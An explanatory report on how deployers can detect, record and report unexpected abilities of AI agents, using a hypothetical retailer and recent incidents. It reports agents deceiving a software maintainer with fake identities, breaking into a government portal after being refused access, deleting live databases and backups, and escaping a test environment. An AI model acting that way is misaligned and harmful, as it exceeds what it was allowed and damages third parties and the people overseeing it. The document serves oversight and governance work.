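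In July 2026, AISI ran one hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add harmful code to a public software project and created false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no evidence of real harm.

The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began reading the agent's records within minutes and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They were partly lucky, because the monitoring covered AISI's network in general and had not been designed to follow the exercise. An agent that sent no unusual traffic might have continued for longer.

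Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of its 35. These rates are hard to interpret because the runs influenced one another. One agent left behind public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose, but it had not expected the agents to use it to deceive real people, and nobody had instructed them to. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the exercise look impossible to complete within its limits, but agents also misbehaved in runs with the right instructions.

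AISI now requires staff to justify internet access each time, is building monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run, and is checking past evaluations for similar behaviour. After a model swap, a customer of an AI company could similarly list the permissions it gave the old model and decide whether the new one should have them.

### The Medicare statistics portal

The breach of an Australian government website is more relevant to ordinary businesses in one respect, because the agent's task had nothing to do with hacking. OpenAI had asked the agent, which was internal and ran without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament.

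Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information.

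Services Australia did not notice the breach. OpenAI found it in a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs, and had documented it internally by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed the agency at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff first saw the message the following afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
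|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw | 88 |

Most of the delay came before the agency received anything. OpenAI took at least 29 days to send an email after it learned of the breach. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that by 24 September the Australian government had made the incident public and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had criticised OpenAI's response. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review.

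OpenAI already knew that its models could break into websites, but it had less reason to expect one to do so during desk research. A deployer that gives an agent a research task might not think to test the agent's hacking ability, or to check whether it stops when a website refuses it access.

In several of the other cases, the models were also unable to finish their tasks as intended. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were stuck on exercises that no model had solved, and some of Anthropic's models could not reach their intended targets. A retailer could test how its assistant behaves when stuck by giving it jobs that it cannot finish with its permissions. For example, the retailer could block the order lookup and watch whether the assistant reports the problem or looks for customers' details elsewhere.

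### Deleted data at ordinary companies

Accounts from ordinary deployers are much less detailed, and most concern data that an agent deleted. The best known comes from PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses and used Cursor, a programming tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company had given the agent a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the software for testing changes, and presumably expected it to leave the live system alone.

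An AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database and all its backups in nine seconds. According to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, the resulting outage lasted 30 hours. People could notice the outage without searching transcripts.

On 25 April, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account saying that three months of customer data had vanished and blaming his suppliers, including Cursor and the model (Baba Aissa, 2026). Many readers blamed him instead, and the title of Baba Aissa's article quotes one of them: *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault").

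The agent should not have deleted live data while working on a test copy, and that is a matter of propensity. But it could delete the data only because it had access to the live database and its backups. The case reveals little about ability, since any program with the right credentials can delete a database.

Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes a similar case at DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data. A Claude Code agent reportedly deleted its live infrastructure, database and backups. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that Atherton helps to edit, has a separate entry on the case. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that reportedly had access to a production server and erased a finished season of television. All of these companies would have been safer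 with backups that the agent couldn't reach, whatever they thought it could do.

A milder case in Atherton's list involves DisMech, an open-source project with an AI agent that helps maintain its data. Somebody had set aside a task for a new contributor to learn from, and the agent reportedly completed it first. The people running the project may well have known that the agent could do such work, but they had apparently not made clear to it that the task was meant to teach a person.

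Atherton's roundup for May to July lists a report that Meta's AI support bot enabled people to take over high-profile Instagram accounts. This may be the most worrying entry for the furniture retailer. A support bot that can change accounts is like an assistant that can issue refunds, because in both cases a stranger can start the conversation and the company bears the consequences.

### How long discovery took

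The table gives the date of each action and the date on which somebody first connected it to the AI system responsible.

| Case | Action | Discovery | Discoverer | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First message board at OpenAI | From 12 May | About 26 May | An internal team | About 2 weeks |
| First Artifactory flaw | 26 June | 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | 9 days |
| Hugging Face intrusion | 11–13 July | 20 July | OpenAI, after a security alert | 9 days from the first break-in |
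| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | 24 July | Anthropic's transcript search | About 3 months for the earliest |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | Anthropic staff collecting transcripts for METR | About 7 months |
| AISI's exercise | 25–28 July | 28 July | AISI's security monitoring | Up to 3 days |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | OpenAI's transcript review | Up to 54 days |
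| PocketOS | April | Presumably the same day | The company | Close to none |

How long discovery took depended less on how serious the action was than on whether it disrupted something. PocketOS lost its live database, which would have been hard to miss. Security alerts caught unusual network traffic or credential use within days. The intrusions that triggered no alert went unnoticed for weeks or months, until somebody searched old transcripts.

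The affected organisations often didn't notice the incidents either. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and the maintainer in AISI's case spotted the harmful code, but Services Australia and the two organisations that Anthropic reached did not notice what had happened. A deployer therefore can't rely on outsiders' complaints to learn what its agent has done to them.

A new ability that breaks nothing, such as writing programs for customers, would probably take longer still to discover.

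### Cases that nobody noticed

The table includes only cases that somebody noticed, so its discovery delays are probably shorter than those across all such incidents. Suppose ten incidents happen every month, and staff discover five of them within the month and the other five after a year. After six months, a table of known cases would list 30 incidents, all discovered quickly, and omit the 30 that nobody had discovered yet. Similarly, a table made in December 2026 can't include an action from that summer that takes a year to discover.

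The timing of that summer's disclosures also reflects when companies looked more than when agents misbehaved. OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led to Anthropic's search, which uncovered incidents from January and April. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists two more disclosures from August. Meta said that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached another company's systems during a test, and a few days later researchers reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, had left its test environment to look up answers.

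Incident databases have a similar problem. Atherton writes that the documented cases are always a fraction of what happens. He also warns against treating clusters in the database as measures of frequency, because they partly reflect what its editors chose to research. For example, the May to July batch contains many reports from Kosovo because he went back through the local news there.

Changes in categories can make incident counts misleading. The roundup for February to April lists 7 failures of agents and other workflow software, out of 109 new incidents, and counts 5 cybersecurity cases separately. The next roundup combines agent and cybersecurity incidents in one category and lists 11, out of 148. On a comparable basis, the number therefore fell slightly, from 12 to 11.

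Companies also have different reasons to publicise incidents. A developer that finds a serious one may have to tell the affected organisations, and staying silent is risky when the public is paying attention. PocketOS's founder had customers without a working service, and he wanted to blame his suppliers. A shop whose assistant gave a few improper refunds has little to gain from announcing them.

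Discoveries of abilities that have harmed nobody are the least likely to be reported. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, defines AI incidents as events that harm people or society, so these discoveries don't qualify. If a clerk at the furniture shop found that the assistant could read handwritten delivery notes, she would probably start using it for that and perhaps tell a colleague. Her manager might not hear about it for months, and other shops using the same model would never hear about it.

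## Getting the finding to the people responsible for oversight

The clerk's discovery that the assistant can read handwritten delivery notes may matter more than she thinks. Suppose the retailer's drivers write on these notes where they left a parcel, and depot staff scan them into the order record. Some notes contain a gate code or a remark that the customer is away until Friday. The assistant could always fetch the scans, because its lookup tool returns any order's full record. That did little harm while the model couldn't read handwriting, but now a stranger who types in another customer's order number might get that customer's gate code.

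Only someone who can change the lookup tool's permissions can fix this. The clerk can't, and she may not know who can.

### Where a finding stops

The clerk discovered the ability while tracing a missing table. The assistant quoted the driver's note, the table turned up next door, and she moved on to the next complaint. She would have had a reason to write to somebody if the assistant had made a mistake, but she saw no reason to report a useful trick. Many findings probably end this way, mentioned to coworkers but never reported.

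If she does tell a colleague, it may not be anyone's job to act on the finding. The engineer is responsible for the harness, the software firm for the model, the depot for the scans and the manager for refunds. Each could reasonably assume that gate codes are someone else's responsibility. The finding also doesn't fit either category on the company's internal reporting form, "fault" or "complaint".

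A finding can also reach a team that isn't responsible for risk. The customer-service team, which watches satisfaction scores, would count the recovered table as a good result. This problem affects specialists too. People at OpenAI saw signs of the agents' message board weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the leaders who handled a later alert did not know about it or did not understand what it meant.

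An approaching launch can also make a finding harder to report. Suppose the retailer plans to open the assistant to customers of a second brand on Thursday. Anyone who reports on Monday that the assistant can read out gate codes may delay the launch, and will have to explain this to people who have worked on it for months. Developers have not settled who decides in such cases either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies that twelve developers had published on managing catastrophic risks. Most of the policies use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and leave it unclear who has the final say.

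The losses multiply. If a finding has to pass through n hands, and p is the chance that it gets past each one, then:

chance of arrival = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ

If four people in turn must act on a finding, and each has a 70 per cent chance of doing so, only 24 per cent of findings get through. If the clerk can write directly to the person who decides, only those two have to act, and the figure rises to 49 per cent. These numbers are invented, and at a careless company everyone's chance will be low, but shortening the chain takes almost no effort.

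### An owner, a form and a record

The retailer can start by naming one person who decides what the assistant may do. A useful guide for choosing that person is the European Commission's *Article 26*, which requires deployers of high-risk systems to give oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". Companies can easily forget the authority. The engineer understands the lookup tool best, but if he needs three signatures to restrict it, the gate codes stay accessible until he has them. The manager is therefore the better choice, with the engineer as her adviser and a deputy for when she is on holiday.

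No law obliges the retailer to appoint a named owner. The European Commission confirms in its FAQ that the AI Act requires no AI officer and no particular internal governance, although providers of high-risk systems need an accountability framework. The practice comes mainly from industries such as banking and aviation. Stelling and colleagues looked for a dedicated executive risk officer in the developers' policies and gave a median score of 0 per cent. Only Anthropic described a similar position in detail. The scores are based only on documents, so some companies may have such an officer without mentioning it. The case for a named owner therefore rests on experience in other industries and on common sense.

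Staff also need an easy way to reach the owner. The reporting form should have a third option: "The assistant did something I didn't think it could do." The clerk shouldn't have to prove anything or explain why the behavior matters. The manager should reply within a day, even if only to say that nothing will change, because people who get no answer tend to stop reporting. If no reports come in for six months, it is more likely that nobody is using the form than that nothing surprising has happened.

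A channel for reporting surprising successes is only a recommendation so far. Even developers have made few commitments of this kind. Stelling and colleagues scored most developers near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, because the developers' policies mainly cover categories chosen in advance, such as biological weapons and hacking. NIST's survey of monitoring also has no separate category for unexpected abilities.

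The manager then needs a written record of what the assistant can do, with the evidence, date and set-up for each entry. It should also list which of the assistant's limitations the retailer is relying on. Nobody at the retailer wrote down that the scans were safe because the model couldn't read them, so nobody thought to check whether that was still true when the model changed. The engineer would have known what to test from an entry such as "cannot read handwriting; customer chats can fetch scans".

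### When to look again

An entry in the record holds only for the set-up in which somebody tested it. Each of the four common changes calls for a different short review:

- After a model swap, the engineer reruns the file of failed tasks and every entry on which a permission depends.
- After fine-tuning, he does the same, and also checks refusals in each language that customers use.
- When he adds a tool, he tries it together with each of the old ones, starting with those that move money or show personal data.
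- When somebody raises the token budget, he repeats the long jobs that used to run out of tokens.

People will forget these reviews unless the software reminds them. An employee who raises a limit so that customers stop getting cut off is not thinking about risk. The engineer can set up the retailer's software to reject a new model name, tool or limit until the manager has approved it. The hourly check on the model's identity can start a review when the host makes a change without notice. A scheduled review, perhaps every six months, covers whatever the other triggers miss.

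This practice has the most evidence behind it. Experiments have shown that abilities and refusals can change after a swap, after fine-tuning and with a larger budget, and AISI's experience with internet access shows what can happen when a review comes too late. This is evidence that reviews are needed, but it doesn't show how many surprises the retailer's review would catch.

### One review, from form to permission

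On Monday, 9 November, the clerk fills in the form. The manager reads it before lunch and asks the engineer to stop customer chats from fetching scans. The engineer saves a copy of the settings and logs so that he can reconstruct what happened, and then blocks the scans. This takes an hour. The manager doesn't wait for tests, because a needless block would only make a few customers ask a clerk about their delivery.

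On Tuesday, the engineer puts 40 invented delivery notes into the copy of the order database. The assistant reads 34 of them without a mistake. The model it used until October is still available to rent and reads only 3, so the change of model explains most of the difference. He then restores the old permissions on the copy and poses as a stranger in 20 chats, asking for the note on somebody else's order, and the assistant reveals the gate code in 3 of them. At that rate, a burglar who opened ten chats would have had an 80 per cent chance of getting a code.

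The engineer also searches the logs for every customer chat since October in which the lookup tool returned a scan and the reply used its text. He finds two, both from customers asking about their own deliveries. If a stranger had received a code, the retailer might have had a legal duty to report it under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, though not under any AI law. Under the GDPR, companies have 72 hours to notify the authority of a personal data leak, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

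On Wednesday, the manager makes the repair permanent. In customer chats, the lookup tool will now return only the signed-in customer's own orders, and no scans. She changes the tool rather than the assistant's instructions because a persistent customer might get past an instruction. The engineer calls the tool directly with other customers' order numbers, and it rejects all of them. He also repeats the 20 chats and gets no codes. That would be weak evidence if the model still had the scans, but the tool no longer supplies them.

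The review also gives the assistant a new job. The depot wants it to type up the drivers' notes, and the manager agrees. Since it made mistakes in 6 of the 40 test notes, a person has to check every gate code before a driver relies on it. The launch for the second brand moves from Thursday to Friday, and the engineer adds this entry to the record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Ability | Reads handwritten delivery notes, including gate codes |
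| Evidence | 34 of 40 invented notes correct; the October model's predecessor read 3 |
| Set-up | Model version, instructions, tools and token budget on 10 November 2026 |
| Found by | A refund clerk, during ordinary work, 9 November |
| Who could have used it | Any customer with another customer's order number |
| Decision | No scans in customer chats; own orders only; depot may use drafts that a person has checked |
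| Owner | The manager |
| Next review | After any change of model, training, tools or budget, and by 10 May 2027 |

The review took 120 runs, which cost 60 euros, and about two days of staff time, which cost 800.

### What European law asks of deployers

The AI Act doesn't require the retailer to report the ability itself. Its reporting rules for deployers and system providers cover only high-risk systems, and a Commission presentation reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025) gives customer-service chatbots as an example of systems that are not high-risk. However, under the Act as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, every deployer has to take measures to support its staff's "AI literacy". Showing clerks what the assistant can do and how to report anything unexpected would be a sensible way to do this.

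Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so a bank that uses AI to rank job applicants will have to monitor the system under Article 26 and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the bank identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Even if no one has been harmed, a bank that has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights must tell the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and suspend use.

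Suppose a recruiter at the bank notices that the software can guess from gaps in a CV which applicants have been seriously ill, and that this may lower their scores. The bank would probably have to report the problem and stop using the software, even if it hadn't rejected anybody yet. It wouldn't have to report a harmless new ability, such as writing poems. Of the rules considered here, Article 26 comes closest to requiring a deployer to report a new ability before it does harm.

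It does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occurred. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law. The provider must report within 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A first report may be incomplete.

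Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* notes that the Commission's draft guidance includes "unexpected behaviors" among possible incidents or malfunctions. The behaviour still has to lead to one of the listed harms, so a surprising ability that nobody has used would not qualify.

Lawyers could disagree about whether Article 73 is already in force. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the postponement covers only Chapter III, which does not include Article 73. But Chapter III contains the article that defines high-risk systems. According to the Commission's presentation, no system counts as high-risk until that definition applies, so duties elsewhere in the Act that depend on the definition have no practical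 effect. Its example was the right to an explanation in Article 86. The same reasoning should hold for Article 73, which would mean that it is formally in force but binds nobody in December 2026.

Once it takes effect, deployers will also face tight deadlines. Under the draft guidance, a deployer has 24 hours to inform the provider (Taylor Wessing, 2025). If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, its reporting duties pass to the deployer, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. Before anything goes wrong, the bank should therefore find out whom to call at its supplier. Services Australia first heard of the Medicare breach through an email to an address for public tip-offs.

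Providers must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation. A company may want to remove a dangerous permission at once, so it should be able to save the old set-up quickly, as the retailer's engineer did.

Developers of the most capable models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents. Those who follow the Code of Practice must track, document and report such incidents and take corrective action, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Developers may depend on customers to tell them about an incident.

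### California and New York

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026 and applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to a suitable authority within 24 hours. Most of the definition concerns death, injury or harm from a catastrophe, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer may therefore have to report behaviour that has hurt nobody, but this rule doesn't require it to report a dangerous capability alone.

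SB 53 also requires the largest developers to give employees who assess such risks an anonymous, internal way to report serious dangers. According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer that violates its own published safety policy can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what counts as a violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that amendments signed on 27 March brought it closer to the Californian law and gave the state's financial regulator broad powers to make and enforce rules. Developers will have 72 hours to disclose an incident instead of 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*,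 a report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model.

The National Law Review puts the revenue threshold for covered developers at $500 million. A furniture chain with higher sales would still not be covered unless it also trained a frontier model. It could report an incident voluntarily, because New York will open its reporting system to the public, according to the insurance publisher IRMI.

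| Law | Whom it binds | Position in December 2026 | Must they report a new ability that has harmed nobody? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, if instructed use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, and deployers who cannot reach them | Probably no practical effect yet | No |
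| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | In force | Only if the model has deceived its developer in a way that shows greater catastrophic risk |
| RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Probably as in California |

### Telling others voluntarily

Other shops that use the software firm's product may be exposing gate codes too. The retailer would help them by telling the firm, which can warn all its customers at once.

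Software companies have long used coordinated disclosure for security flaws. The finder tells the maker privately, allows time for a repair and publishes the details afterwards, if at all. OpenAI reported the first Artifactory flaw to JFrog this way. Several AI developers also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reports of security holes or ways around a model's safeguards. Few of these schemes would cover a report that the model can now read handwriting, because the flaw was in what the retailer had let the assistant fetch, not in the model's ability to read it.

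In 2025, Longpre and colleagues proposed broader disclosure schemes for general-purpose AI, with a standard report form, legal protection for people who test models in good faith, and a centre that passes each report to every company whose product may have the same problem. The centre would suit abilities that many deployers' products share, but it is still a proposal, and it was designed more for outside researchers than for shop clerks.

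Incident reporting schemes don't help much with a harmless new ability either. The European Commission wants European reporting to fit with the OECD's Common Reporting Framework, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*, but that framework covers incidents and hazards. The AI Incident Database collects cases of harm or near harm. The most useful recipient for a report of a harmless ability is the retailer's supplier, followed by the model's developer.

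### Who should do the work

The developer could have found out that its new model reads handwriting, but only the retailer could have known that its delivery notes contain gate codes and that any customer's chat could fetch them. Policy researchers disagree about which company should carry more of the burden.

Williams and colleagues, who studied companies that modify other companies' models, set out three options for governments. Governments could require these companies, for example, to test modified models for new dangerous abilities and report incidents. They could instead require the original developers to reduce the risks of modification, for example by building in safeguards or restricting what customers may change. Or they could pass no new rules and rely on voluntary guidance and clearer liability law.

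There is a strong case for starting with developers, who are few and generally well funded. A test that one of them runs can serve thousands of customers, and they have information that nobody else has. Punzi and colleagues argue that when a developer withholds technical details, a company building recruitment software lacks evidence, and the deployer then struggles to oversee the software. Giving a bank a legal duty to supervise software won't achieve much if the bank doesn't know how the software produces its scores.

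But developers can't predict every use or modification, and a customer can undo some of the developer's precautions by fine-tuning. Strict rules might lead developers to forbid useful changes along with risky ones. If their safeguards failed, a regulator with powers only over developers could not act directly against the company that made the risky change.

Developers' current policies are also a poor substitute for checks by deployers. Stelling and colleagues gave them overall scores from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. The standard is demanding, since it borrows from nuclear power and aviation and comes partly from the same organisation, SaferAI. A developer that adopted the best practice of its peers on every point would score only 54 per cent. Even a perfect policy would be about catastrophes, so it would not cover everyday matters such as a furniture shop's delivery notes.

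Williams and colleagues conclude that governments should issue voluntary guidance and that rules for developers will be necessary. They would add duties for companies that modify models only if those companies can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Their proposals don't cover anyone who uses a model without modifying it. The proposals clearly cover the retailer's software firm, because it fine-tunes. They may also cover the retailer, which connected the model to its own tools, because Williams and colleagues count scaffolding as a modification.

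Relying on the developer is reasonable for biological weapons or large cyberattacks, where its safeguards can protect everyone at once. It works less well for everyday harms. However well the developer tests its model, someone at the retailer has to decide what the lookup tool may return, because nobody else can see the scans or change the permission. The developer can make that decision easier by announcing that the new model reads handwriting.

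### Small firms and dangerous details

A shop with six employees may object that it has no time to assign owners, keep records and hold reviews, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that rules can weigh more heavily on small companies. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published a warning from an adviser about this. The adviser has seen smaller firms spend weeks deciding whether they are providers or deployers under the AI Act and then stop, with no evidence of how they monitor their systems or escalate problems. The Digital Omnibus gives small firms simpler paperwork and lower penalties, but White & Case says many of the underlying requirements remain.

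Deployers can do less of this work when the assistant has less access. A chatbot that answers questions about opening hours and has no tools needs only a few lines in a shared document. The furniture retailer's assistant can move money and see personal data, so four reviews a year like the one in November are worth their total cost of about 3,400 euros, given that the retailer might lose 10,000 euros a month to improper refunds. Suppliers can also spread the cost of testing across their customers. If the software firm ran the 5,400-euro week of tests once for 200 shops, each would pay 27 euros. Each shop would still have to check the tools it had added.

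A record of harmful abilities could also help anyone who wants to exploit them. A page that explains how to get gate codes or split refunds could tempt a dishonest employee, and a public report could reach thousands of strangers before other shops have fixed their systems.

That is a good reason to limit who can read the details, but they should still be written down. The retailer can keep the exact prompts in a file that only the manager and the engineer can open, and use a separate entry to tell the clerks that the assistant can read delivery notes and must not show them to customers. The software firm needs the prompts to reproduce the problem. Other shops need to know only which permission to change, which the firm can tell them without explaining the trick.

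Keeping the finding quiet is also risky, because customers may discover the same ability without reading the record. The clerk found it by accident while she was looking for a table.
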